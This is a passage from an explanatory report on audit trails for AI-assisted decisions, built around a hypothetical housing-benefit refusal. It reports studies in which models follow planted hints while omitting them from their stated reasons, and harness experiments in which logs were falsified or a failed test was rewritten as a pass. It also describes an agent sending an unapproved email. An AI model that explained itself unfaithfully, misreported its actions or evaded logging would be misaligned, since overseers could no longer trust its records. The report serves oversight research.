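The human entries matter even more when nothing technical happens, as when the policy team kept the cut-off at 70 after the company's warning. Under Ojewale and colleagues' design, a concern should itself become an entry, followed by who examined it and what they decided. The agency could reduce the risk that nobody enters the concern by having suppliers send warnings to a shared address that opens an incident automatically.

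The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code attached to existing tools record events such as a new version going live, while a form prompts people for the details of approvals. The storage layer adds each event to the end of the log, with a code that would expose later changes and shared identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. In the use layer, an auditor filters the log by those identifiers and could, for example, list every event recorded for the housing model between September and April, or compare two versions. An organisation can also add rules for high-risk systems, such as requiring an approval before any deployment.

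Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version of this to show that it takes little extra code. They have not reported using it in a working institution, and they say that the order of events does not establish that one caused another. In their hypothetical bank, investigators would no longer have to reconstruct versions and approvals from memory, but would still have to interview staff.

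When several organisations are involved, they must agree on which records each will keep. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that developers of AI agents build the logging, including records of plans the agent rejected, and that deployers adapt and protect it. Where several agents work together, it suggests that whoever runs the software coordinating them should keep their audit trails consistent. By analogy, the housing agency would be responsible for connecting the records from its own review screen, the payroll feed and the company's model.

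Such logs do not cover work done outside the official software. One interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described colleagues copying AI-generated text into their work with no trace of where it came from, and called the lack of traceability a significant issue. If a housing caseworker pasted a claimant's letter into a chatbot and relied on its summary, the agency's records would not show that the decision was AI-assisted.

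### Ten questions about one decision

An auditor could reconstruct the housing model's history from the combined log and still not learn why the agency refused this woman. TechTarget, a trade publication, distinguishes an audit trail, which shows that events occurred, from a "decision trail", which also preserves the evidence available, how the AI interpreted it and what the reviewer saw. What the reviewer saw matters because a recruiter who reads only an AI summary of an interview has not based the decision on the interview itself.

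In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026), an independent researcher in Germany, works out what the record of a single decision must contain. The paper covers decisions in which somebody with authority, or a rule, gives an unsettled matter a status, such as "refused". Someone who was not there should be able to use the record and the documents it cites to explain the status, bound it (know what it may and may not be relied on for), re-derive the decision, and challenge it.

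Brandes derives ten questions from these uses. Each question is included because at least one use fails if a record answers the other nine but not that one. The last column of the table gives grades for a real format, the one online platforms use to report to a public EU database why they restricted a post or an account.

| Question | Uses that need the answer | Can the EU format answer it? |
|---|---|---|
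| 1. What did somebody assert, and who? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Partly |
| 2. Why was the matter unsettled? | Explain, bound | No |
| 3. What material did the decider consider? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Yes |
| 4. Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | Yes |
| 5. Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Yes |
| 6. What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold? | All four | Yes |
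| 7. What does the result not establish? | Bound | Partly |
| 8. What must stay true for it to hold? | Bound, challenge | No |
| 9. Can anyone re-derive it, and which parts can they not? | Re-derive | No |
| 10. Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | Challenge | No |

A record can answer all ten questions and still be vague or false. Brandes separates four properties that people easily confuse. A record is well-formed if the required fields are present, filled in and consistent with one another, which software can check. It is adequate if the answers are specific enough to use, which someone has to read them to judge. "Refused in line with policy" fills the field for question 5 but doesn't explain the refusal. A record is true if it describes what really happened. One that lists payslips as evidence when nobody opened them may look perfect, and only another source, such as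 a log of opened files, could show that it is false. The fourth property is whether the decision itself was right.

Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is adequate and true, even if the decision was wrong. A sufficient record is most valuable then, because it lets a stranger find the mistake.

### Valid forms with nothing in them

Brandes wrote three fictional records to see what automatic checks can catch. They covered a label in a dataset, the release of an image and a change in a register of clinical trials. Brandes then made 164 defective variants, each with a single fault. A check against the standard format caught all 51 variants that lacked a required section but none of the other 113, which had blank answers, missing specialist fields or internal contradictions. It also passed a record in which all 19 answer fields were empty.

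Three further checks caught the remaining variants. Brandes designed both the faults and the checks, so that result means little, and the 164 variants don't show how often real records are defective. Two other constructed records are better evidence, because they passed every check. One falsely reported a split vote on the dataset label as unanimous. The other honestly described a wrong decision. A system had flagged a change to a clinical trial under a rule for changes made after enrolment began, although the dates in the record showed that the change was made earlier. No general check detected this error, but a reader could find it by applying the rule to the dates.

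The EU format covers four of the ten questions fully, two partly and four not at all. The law requires platforms to tell the affected user how to challenge a restriction, but the public record has no field for this. Brandes also examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, though the format has a field for that explanation. One platform filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Only two statements touched on any of the four questions the format leaves out.

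This is a small test by a single author. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its grades, without an independent human coder. All but two statements came from the same day, in a database that listed more than 4.7 billion. Nobody has tested whether such a record helps readers explain or challenge decisions. Still, "VIDE" shows that making a field compulsory does not guarantee an answer.

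### Reasons written at the time

The fifth question is how the decider applied the rule, and the answer is much more useful if someone recorded it at the time of the decision. American courts judge a public agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Brandes traces this to a 1943 Supreme Court ruling and cites a 2020 ruling that let an agency elaborate on its original reasons but not supply new ones. Otherwise, people challenging a decision would have to contend with changing justifications. EU institutions have a general duty to state reasons. English law has no such general duty, although Cobbe and colleagues note that withholding reasons for a consequential decision can sometimes be unlawful.

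Suppose nobody at the housing agency wrote down a reason in April, and the woman appeals in June. The official drafting the agency's reply now knows that the payroll data were wrong and looks through the file for a better reason. The official sees that she reported her new job a week late and gives that as the reason for the refusal. It may be accurate and might even be a lawful ground, but nobody considered it in April. A tribunal with only this reply could not tell that the reason was added later, and would have no cause to ask about the model or the cut-off.

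One of Brandes's checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. The date is itself an entry, so it also needs protection against later changes. Writing reasons down promptly rules out hindsight, but the reasons can still be rationalisations made in deference to the model. A caseworker who has just seen a score of 78 and types "second job not declared" may be explaining the score rather than a conclusion of their own.

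### Why running it again may fail

If the agency has kept the exact inputs, model and settings, an investigator can run the claim through the model again instead of relying on recorded reasons. But any of these may be gone.

The data are the most likely to have changed. By June the old employer has reported the leaving date, so the claim might now score 15. That score would be good evidence that the late report caused the high score, but it would not reproduce what the caseworker saw. The agency needs a saved copy of the 2 April payroll extract to do that, because a link to the live database would return the corrected entry.

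The software company may also have retired version 4.2. Unless the contract requires it to keep a working copy, the version number then identifies something that nobody can run. With online services, the supplier may also update a model without changing its name. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) reports results for the model DeepSeek-R1 that differ greatly from those of an earlier study, and gives a possible update between the two studies as one of three likely explanations.

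A language model can give different answers to the same input. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends logging inputs and outputs, and storing the model's intermediate calculations where reproducing the result requires them. The organisation can then use the stored calculations to check whether recording the starting values for the model's random choices would be enough to recreate them. If it does not store the calculations, it must justify that decision.

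However, an auditor may not need to reproduce a model's output exactly. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that an auditor of a software project needs to reconstruct which inputs produced a result, which checks it passed and how it was accepted, whether or not the model would write the same words again. Similarly, the housing agency would keep the score of 78 itself, the data behind it and a record of how staff turned it into a refusal.

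Another approach is to give the model less to decide. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes *VERDICT*, a system for matching patients to clinical trials. It uses language models to turn the trial's requirements and the patient's notes into formal statements, and marks each requirement as observed, assumed or unresolved. A conventional logic program then works out whether the patient is eligible, which assumptions the result depends on and what would reverse it. A clinician can correct an assumption and rerun the logic program. A benefits agency could similarly have a model read payslips and let a fixed rule decide. The model might still misread a payslip, but the misreading would be in the record for someone to find. The method does not help where a decision depends on judgement that nobody can write as a formal rule.

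### What a model's own reasons are worth

Suppose the agency replaces its scoring model with a language model that writes a paragraph supporting each suggestion. Whether that paragraph answers the fifth question depends on its faithfulness, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. If the stated reasons played no part in the decision, they are what *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) calls "a fabricated paper trail".

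Researchers test this by giving a model a hint and checking whether its stated reasoning acknowledges following it. Young put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models, first plainly and then with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and another AI model judged whether their reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did in about 70 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. The figure was 53.9 per cent when the hint was the professor's opinion and 35.5 per cent when it was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier.

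Young also compared the reasoning that models write before answering with their final answers. A rough keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. An institution that files only the final answer may therefore be discarding the text more likely to contain such an acknowledgement.

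The figures depend on the method. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 per cent, whereas Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent. The model may have changed between the studies, and Young used more explicit hints and a broader standard for what counted as an acknowledgement. Judging the same answers another way raised Young's overall figure to 82.6 per cent. Exam questions with planted hints also differ from benefit claims, and newer models may do better or worse. But the hints resemble things in real files. If a previous official had written "probably has a second job" on the woman's claim, a language model might follow that opinion but mention only payroll data in its explanation.

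*Follow the Norm* (2026) defends such rationales as evidence for auditors. It cites Bovens's definition of accountability, under which a forum judges the explanation an actor offers, not the actor's unobservable inner processes. The paper argues that even a rationale composed after the fact reveals which values a model favours. This is a fair argument for studying a model's tendencies across thousands of answers. For the refused claim, though, the actor under Bovens's definition is the agency. If the agency adopts the paragraph as its reason, it must defend the paragraph before a tribunal, whether or not the paragraph describes how the model reached its suggestion. The paragraph remains weak evidence of what produced the suggestion until someone tests it.

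Such tests are possible while the model is still available. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats written reasoning as weak evidence when researchers can alter it without changing the answer. An agency could also alter the input. If the paragraph gives the second employer as the reason for a refusal, an investigator can remove that employer from the input and run the model again. If the model still suggests a refusal, the second employer cannot have been the deciding factor by itself.

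Checking quotations is easier but establishes less. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) describes software for automated job interviews that checks whether each passage an AI model quotes appears in the candidate's answer. The software withheld full verification from only six of 648 assessments and reduced disagreements with the reference judgements from nine to eight. A genuine quotation can still be irrelevant or misread, as with the woman's payroll data, which did list two employers in March.

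### The refusal, fully recorded

The next two tables show the records the agency could have kept. They assume the caseworker spent forty seconds on the claim, the payslips were in the file, and the agency asks staff for a one-sentence reason even when they agree with the model. The first table records the decision, in the order of Brandes's questions.

| Field | Entry | Choice it recovers |
|---|---|---|
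| 1. Assertion | Claimant states that she is entitled to housing benefit and changed jobs in March | |
| 2. Why unsettled | Claim form shows one job following another; payroll data show two at once | |
| 3. Material | Claim form; payroll extract of 2 April; score 78 from version 4.2. Payslips in file, not opened | What the caseworker consulted |
| 4. Decider | Manager, 30 April, in a batch of 412, no files opened. Caseworker 117 confirmed on 9 April, 10.42, after forty seconds, with 400 claims in the queue | Confirming the refusal; approving the batch |
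| 5. Rule and application | Refuse if income is undeclared. Caseworker's reason, 9 April: "Second job in March not declared" | The ground for confirming |
| 6. Result | Benefit refused from April, unless the agency reverses the decision or accepts a new claim | |
| 7. Not established | That she held two jobs at once, or meant to deceive | |
| 8. Depends on | The old employer's entry being up to date. Reopen if it reports a leaving date | |
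| 9. Re-derivation | Possible for the score, with version 4.2 and the stored extract. Not possible for the caseworker's judgement | |
| 10. Challenge | Another caseworker, then the tribunal. Payslips or a letter from the old employer would be grounds | |

The second table lists the records it cites, which recover the choices made before the claim arrived.

| Linked record | Entry | Choice it recovers |
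|---|---|---|
| Minutes and specification | Agency asks for a suggested refusal beside each score; signed by the head of benefits | Adding a suggested refusal |
| Company's release notes for 4.2 | An employer counts as current until it reports a leaving date; names the engineer | Treating old jobs as current |
| Approval, September | Cut-off of 70 chosen over 75 and 80, with the errors expected from each and the savings target; signed by the head of policy | Setting the cut-off |
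| Incident, February | Company's warning that one in five claims between 70 and 80 is true; who opened it; decision to keep 70, with the reason | Keeping the cut-off |
| Review screen specification | One sentence to confirm a refusal, a full form to overturn one; names the designer | Making it easier to agree than to disagree |
| Delegation of powers | The model's owner may not suspend it; signed by senior managers | Leaving the owner without authority |

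A stranger could find the mistake from the first table alone. The payslips would have settled the conflict in field 2, but nobody opened them. The software should record that they weren't opened, because a caseworker filling in the form by hand has a strong incentive to leave it out.

Field 4 requires the agency to name one person who made the decision. That has to be the manager, because no letter could go out until the manager signed it, and the entry shows how little the manager knew. Field 8 could have spared the woman an appeal. When her old employer finally reported her leaving date, the agency's software could have found every refusal that depended on the earlier entry and sent each one back to a caseworker.

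Field 5 is the weakest because the caseworker's sentence about an undeclared second job may not match what the caseworker thought.

### Cost, retention and privacy

The agency would write the documents in the second table once and cite them in every refusal. Software could fill in most of the first table, leaving the caseworker to write fields 2 and 5. If that took two minutes per claim, the 412 refusals would need almost 14 hours of staff time. Checking the same claims properly, at ten minutes each, would take about 69 hours, so writing the fields would take far less time than the work they are supposed to describe. A caseworker who has not checked a claim will also struggle to write anything specific in them.

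Ojewale and colleagues expect a busy system to generate millions of technical log entries. Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything needs vast storage and can make the important entries hard to find. Staff may also behave differently once they know what the system records, and estimates of storage costs don't include this effect.

To limit how much is logged and exposed, Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging a redacted summary and a hash (a short code computed from the full document) and keeping the document in a more closely guarded store. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that a document is the original, but cannot recover the document from it, so if the agency deletes the payroll extract and keeps only its hash, nobody can run the claim again.

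Brandes does not address retention, which is difficult because linked records must be kept together. The September approval must be kept for as long as anyone can challenge any refusal made under that cut-off, which may be years after the agency has moved to a different figure. The same applies to the company's copy of version 4.2. A schedule that deletes each type of document at a fixed age would destroy the approval while some refusals that depend on it could still be appealed.

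Detailed records can also harm the people in them. Cobbe and colleagues warn that a breach could expose revealing information, especially about vulnerable people, and that police or surveillance programmes may take an interest in the records. A housing file, for example, shows where someone lives, works and banks. Ojewale and colleagues add that logs should not become a pretext for watching staff, which is a danger when the logs record how many seconds caseworker 117 spent on each claim. Both papers recommend restricting access to the logs and recording who looks at them.

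These risks mainly concern the records in the first table. The documents in the second contain nothing about claimants and very little about staff beyond names and job titles. The software company may object to releasing its notes on commercial grounds, but the agency could not cite claimants' privacy to withhold the records of who chose 70 and why.

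## What can an investigator establish from an audit trail?

Suppose the refused claim reaches an outside investigator a year later, and the agency hands over its audit trail. The investigator was not there in April, and the agency wrote nearly all of the trail. What the investigator can establish from it depends on who wrote each part and how precisely the agency states what it wants to prove.

### A claim that records can settle

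The agency might say that a caseworker checks every refusal. No record can show whether that is true, because the statement doesn't specify what counts as checking or which refusals it covers. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts a requirement from professional auditing, where auditors must ask whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before they accept a job. Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict. The table applies these four requirements to the agency's statement.

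| Element | The agency's claim, made checkable |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Caseworkers must open the payslips before confirming a refusal (rules in force in April) |
| Actions and period | All refusals in the April batch |
| Records and their writers | Case log (benefits team); log of opened files (IT department); list of letters posted (postal contractor) |
| Decision rule | One refusal without opened payslips contradicts the claim; support requires that every letter match a refusal in the case log and payslips opened beforehand |

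If the agency could choose the rule after seeing how bad the log of opened files was, it could say that "checks" had meant reading the score.

The auditor reaches one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that any action it covers broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every such action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

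### A month of emails

Zhao's main example is an invented firm whose AI agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm says that a person approves every external email, but its written policy covers only those with attachments. Each of these must fall within a permission, called a grant, that names the recipient and the exact attachment. A signed-in person must have approved the grant beforehand. The auditor tests the claim that every such email in March 2026 met this policy.

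The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records the grants, and a mail gateway records every external email it delivers. The agent controls neither the server nor the gateway.

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Configuration only: the agent may email any address, and the system has an approval step | Claim undecidable, because a configuration contains no emails |
| First email: the server logged a grant four seconds before the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient | This email complied |
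| Second email: it went to a press address after a confirmation in the agent's chat window, and the server's log holds no grant for it | This email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| Third email: the agent's log mentions no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| Fourth email: it appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's signed log | Undecidable for this email, because a person may have used the agent's account |

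Somebody probably clicked "confirm" before the second email went out. But the agent itself wrote the log entry for that click, and according to a draft internet standard that Zhao cites, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The log has no grant for the third email either, but it would be a mistake to call that email a violation, because the grant may have been in the hour of the log that was lost. Zhao would report the loss separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

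The second email contradicts the claim about the whole of March, however well the firm handled the others. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every delivery in the gateway's log to a grant. The housing agency's claim is also easier to refute than to support. Caseworker 117 confirmed the woman's refusal without opening the payslips, which contradicts the claim even if staff opened them in the other 411 cases. The investigator infers this from the lack of an entry in the log of opened files, so the finding is valid only if that log is complete for the period. If the log had a gap on 9 April, the investigator could not tell whether the caseworker had left the payslips unopened or the log had failed to record their opening.

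### When two histories leave the same records

Zhao proves that auditors cannot always determine from the records whether a claim is true. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. By Zhao's lemma, if two possible histories leave exactly the same records but the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both.

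The rule uses only the records, so it returns the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the history where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the one where it is true, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

Zhao uses the lemma to derive three conditions for supporting a claim. The first is coverage. Suppose the investigator has only the benefits team's case log, and every entry is in order. The team could also have refused one more benefit claim without opening the payslips and left it out of the log. The log would be the same either way, so it can never support the claim by itself. The investigator needs other evidence, such as the postal contractor's list of letters, to rule out the extra refusal. Comparing the list with the log would reveal letters with no log entry and log entries with no letter.

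The second condition is an independent record that ties each approval to the exact action approved, including the details that determine its effect. For the emails, these are the recipient and the attachment. The housing manager signed "the batch of 412 refusals", and if the record doesn't list the claims, someone could later swap one for another. Attaching the list to the signature would prevent this without requiring 412 signatures. Zhao accepts batch approvals and thinks that asking people to approve every action separately may encourage them to defer to the system.

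The third condition is that the auditor must check a record's completeness separately from its integrity. Proof of integrity shows that nobody has changed the entries since they were written, but it is no evidence that the record contains everything it should.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A mail gateway is little help if the agent can send messages another way. Zhao's proofs also assume that the independent writers are accurate and outside the control of whoever is being audited. The housing agency's IT department might count as independent in an inquiry into the benefits team, but hardly in one into the chief executive who runs both. Zhao has not yet tested the method on real records.

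### One missing field

Nian and colleagues, whose framework Zhao extends, list five things an auditor needs from a trail. They consider all five necessary because a trail can provide any four and still lack the fifth.

| Condition | Auditor's question | How the housing trail could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows that the model scored the claim, but not the data it received |
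| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The caseworker first granted the claim and the manager sent it back, but the log has only the final refusal |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | The log has no field for documents opened |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the caseworker, but not who asked for suggested refusals |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone rely on the record? | Staff can edit old entries without leaving a trace |

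They prove that a gap like the one in the third row makes a rule uncheckable, no matter what else the software logs. Adding a field for documents opened would make the payslip rule checkable in later cases, but not in April's.

Better records need not slow a system down much. Nian and colleagues report tests of a tool that intercepts an AI agent's actions before they happen and can block them or send them to a person for approval. The tool writes a signed record of each decision, and in these tests it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

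Researchers have also described a last resort for when logs have disappeared. Each agent's text carries a faint statistical pattern set by a secret key, and an auditor with the key can estimate which agent wrote which passage. In tests with teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly. But when the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, it named the right agent only 21.5 to 24.5 per cent of the time, compared with at most 4.2 per cent for other methods. The method also cannot show whether anyone followed a policy.

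### What hash chains and signatures protect

Suppliers often describe their logs as tamper-proof. Usually this means that the log uses a hash chain, which works as follows.

1. The software puts the first entry through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, and there is no practical way to find another text with the same one.
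2. It puts the second entry through the function together with the first entry's code, then the third entry together with the second code, and so on. If eᵢ is an entry and hᵢ its code, then hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).
3. To check the log, an auditor recalculates every code. If someone has changed the cut-off in entry 40 from 75 to 70, the stored code for entry 40 no longer matches.

*AuditWeave* (2026), which describes an evidence log for AI-assisted work, acknowledges that anyone who controls the storage can get round this by changing an entry and recalculating the entire chain. The remedy is to give the latest code regularly to somebody outside. If the agency had sent it to the tribunal every night, a rewritten chain would no longer match the tribunal's copies.

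A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote an entry. The writer computes the signature from the text and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that it belongs to exactly that text. This establishes which key was used, but not who used it. Nian and colleagues rank these protections in four levels: none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained and signed.

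Even the highest level protects entries only after they are written. *AuditWeave* assumes that the software records events accurately. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a similar design, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it cannot guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

*HANSARD* (2026) proposes a partial solution in which separate recorders log five things an AI agent can hardly avoid doing: calling a model, using a tool, messaging another agent, writing to memory and delegating work. Each recorder numbers its entries in order, so if entry 57 is followed by entry 59, an auditor knows that entry 58 is missing. But this only works for channels that have a recorder. If the housing manager told caseworkers in a corridor to stop overturning refusals, there would be no gap in the numbers.

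### Twenty-eight false records

*HEARSAY* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an auditor can learn from the records of AI agents that write software. The program that runs such an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and also writes the log. None of the 16 agent frameworks it examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Three kept a log that nobody was supposed to alter later, but their own software wrote it. The other thirteen kept no such log.

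The researchers then added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain verified all 28 records because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them. Zhao's proofs allow for omissions but assume that the audited party never invents an action, so real logs could be less reliable than those in Zhao's model.

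Records can also be wrong without any deceit. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model again, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs in one set, the record was missing replies rejected for this reason or one other. Each record looked orderly, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had kept a second record outside the harness.

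Reading an audit trail carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Three AI models read the logs of 140 runs and correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 91, 81 and 74 per cent of them. Given only the final code, they named it in 17 per cent or less, so the logs clearly helped. But when the researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, the same models had trouble telling the altered copies from the originals. Twenty volunteers read the same records, with three people judging each copy and the majority view taken as the answer.

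| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human volunteers | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 did best, detecting about half the alterations with few false alarms. Gemini detected more, but only because it flagged so many records. The researchers had kept the alterations subtle enough that a strong model could not identify the altered copy when given both versions side by side, so clumsier tampering would be easier to detect.

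Each model also had to quote the passages it relied on and label which were corroborated, meaning that they came from something other than the agent's own account. All three overstated the share of their evidence that was corroborated, by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points. An investigator who gives a log to an AI model and receives a confident, well-referenced report should therefore check who wrote the quoted passages.

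### A second writer

Dai and colleagues kept an independent record, which they call a ledger, outside the harness. It logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, every process the harness started, and every file it changed. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's own record to look for items the harness had left out or added.

In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before any runs began. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for added or changed items raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of those 84, because SWE-agent had dropped real tool calls.

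In an earlier test, the number of false alarms depended heavily on the rules. The comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations but, under the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms occurred for a harmless reason: a run's final tool output never goes back to the model. After reading the records, the researchers added further exceptions, which reduced the false alarms to one. An agency that introduced such a system should expect a similar period of adjustment.

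The researchers also tried to defeat the ledger by having a model, given the rules, add false passages to the records. None of its newly written passages got through, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence did, before the researchers added a line of code to block them. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the model received the result, so the ledger's copy of the conversation also contained the false result. The ledger's process record exposed the change in all 11 runs where the software test had failed, because it included the test program's exit code.

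Someone who controlled both records could still rewrite them to match. In the strictest test, however, the model's provider had kept its own copy of all 708 calls, and these copies matched the ledger exactly. The housing agency could have a similar safeguard if the software company ran the scoring model on its own servers and kept each request. If the agency then changed a score from 78 to 68 in its log, an investigator could detect the change by checking the company's records. The company is not neutral, since it may have to pay for errors in matching payroll data, but it has little reason to help the agency hide a mistake.

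The experiment covered 14 programming tasks of up to seven minutes each, and nearly everything of interest in them passed through software, which is not true of benefit decisions. A ledger could establish that a payslip was on the caseworker's screen, but it would not record a caseworker reading a paper copy. It also establishes only that a message was sent, not that it was true. The late payroll data would look the same in both records.

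### Finding the decisive step

Even with a complete and accurate trail, an investigator may have to search hundreds of entries for the step responsible for a bad outcome. Researchers who study failures in AI agents call this search "failure attribution". The first benchmark for it, Who&When, appeared in 2025 and contains 184 failed tasks, mostly by teams of agents. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error. In early tests, AI models identified the right agent in slightly more than half the cases and the right step in about 13 per cent.

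Part of the trouble was that Who&When's logs record what each agent wrote but not what it had been shown, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. They estimate that nobody could reliably identify the cause from such a log in at least 21 per cent of the benchmark's cases. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures, each with the full inputs, the tools' logs and a working copy of the system. An AI model that could search these records named the right component (an agent, or a part of one such as its planner) in 65.9 per cent of cases and the right step in 30.3 per cent. When it could also rerun the system from a suspected step after changing something, it found the right step in 33.3 per cent.

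When the researchers then hid the inputs and the system description, accuracy fell to about 54 per cent for the component and 17 per cent for the step. A housing log has the same defect if it records the caseworker's click but not what was on the screen.

The benchmarks also define the decisive step differently. Who&When defines it as the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success, while TraceElephant defines it as the point at which failure became inevitable. If one component makes a mistake and a second fails in its job of catching it, TraceElephant's definition attributes the failure to the second, because the task could still have succeeded until then. For the refused claim, the decisive step would probably be the model's score of 78 under the first definition, but it would be the manager's signature under the second, because the manager could have stopped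 the refusal until 30 April.

Chen and colleagues' definition makes sense for developers, who want to know which safeguard to repair. But using it to assign blame would put the blame on whoever checks last, even if that person had 412 claims to check and no time to do so. An investigator who uses a tool to find "the responsible step" should learn which definition it follows before naming anyone in a report.

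### Longer runs and newer methods

The failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) are closer to a long institutional process. The 1,140 runs average 156 steps, and in half of them at least 48 more steps followed the original error. The best method in the study found the exact step where the error occurred in 24.1 per cent of runs and the responsible role in 51.1 per cent. Always naming the role most often at fault in each type of task would have been right 40.3 per cent of the time, which makes the second figure less impressive.

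*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result, using the points where one agent handed work to another to choose which steps to examine closely. It found the right step in 45 to 47 per cent of the Who&When cases with three different models, and in 22 to 24 per cent of the longer runs in LongRCA Bench.

Tracing a wrong answer back to its source may not reveal where the error occurred. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, give the example of a question about which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. One agent's program correctly answered Braintree and Honolulu, but a second agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong answer carried through to the end. Tracing that answer to its source leads to the program, which made no mistake. Guo and colleagues therefore also examine how each step used the information it received. In four sets of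 failures, adding this check improved accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points over tracing alone. In the housing case, the trail leads back to payroll data that did list two employers, and the error came from reading this as two jobs held at the same time.

Their results also depend heavily on the kind of failure. Besides Who&When, they used *Who&When Pro*, a set of 12,326 failures made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error. The step that caused each failure is therefore known with certainty, but planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The four studies in the table used different models and methods, and some of the models had the correct answer to the failed task, so small differences in results mean little.

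| Failures | Number | Right component or role | Right step | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | 126 | 71.4% | 52.4% | Luo and colleagues |
| Who&When, long runs | 58 | 65.5% | 32.8% | Luo and colleagues |
| TraceElephant, without reruns | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 51.1% | 24.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| *Who&When Pro*, one agent system | 811 | 84.0% | 80.9% | Guo and colleagues |

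The last row and the long Who&When runs come from the same agent system, Magentic-One, but the planted failures are in much shorter runs, so length may explain part of the difference.

More capable models have reduced the problem but not solved it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several commercial models directly which agent and step had caused a failure. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy on short runs, at 52.4 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best on long runs, at 39.3 per cent. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1 per cent of the long runs. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

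The same study found that the internal activity of small open models seems to contain more information about the failure than their answers do. A simple classifier trained on that activity in one model, Qwen 7B, picked the right step in 47.6 per cent of short runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3 per cent.

### When people disagree about the step

Every accuracy figure depends on there being one right answer. Zhang and colleagues had 22 computer science students annotate their failed runs, and gave some runs to more than one student. Two students who read the same run agreed on the responsible role 66.1 per cent of the time and on the exact step only 40.3 per cent. In 38.1 per cent of pairs, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements, and the researchers dropped 60 of the 1,200 runs they reviewed, including cases that stayed ambiguous.

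When there are many connected steps, more than one answer can be reasonable, though some of the students were presumably careless or tired. In the refused claim, for example, the decisive step depends on which of the two definitions is used. An investigator should treat these tools' output as a list of places to look, and ask whether another reader would choose the same place.

The tools also search only the steps of a single run. For the housing claim, these would begin with the form and the payroll data and end with the manager's signature. The policy team chose the cut-off before the run, so a tool would not find those choices. Even if it identified the right step, the investigator could still overlook that team unless somebody also followed the links from the decision record to the earlier approvals.

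### Understanding, intent and liability

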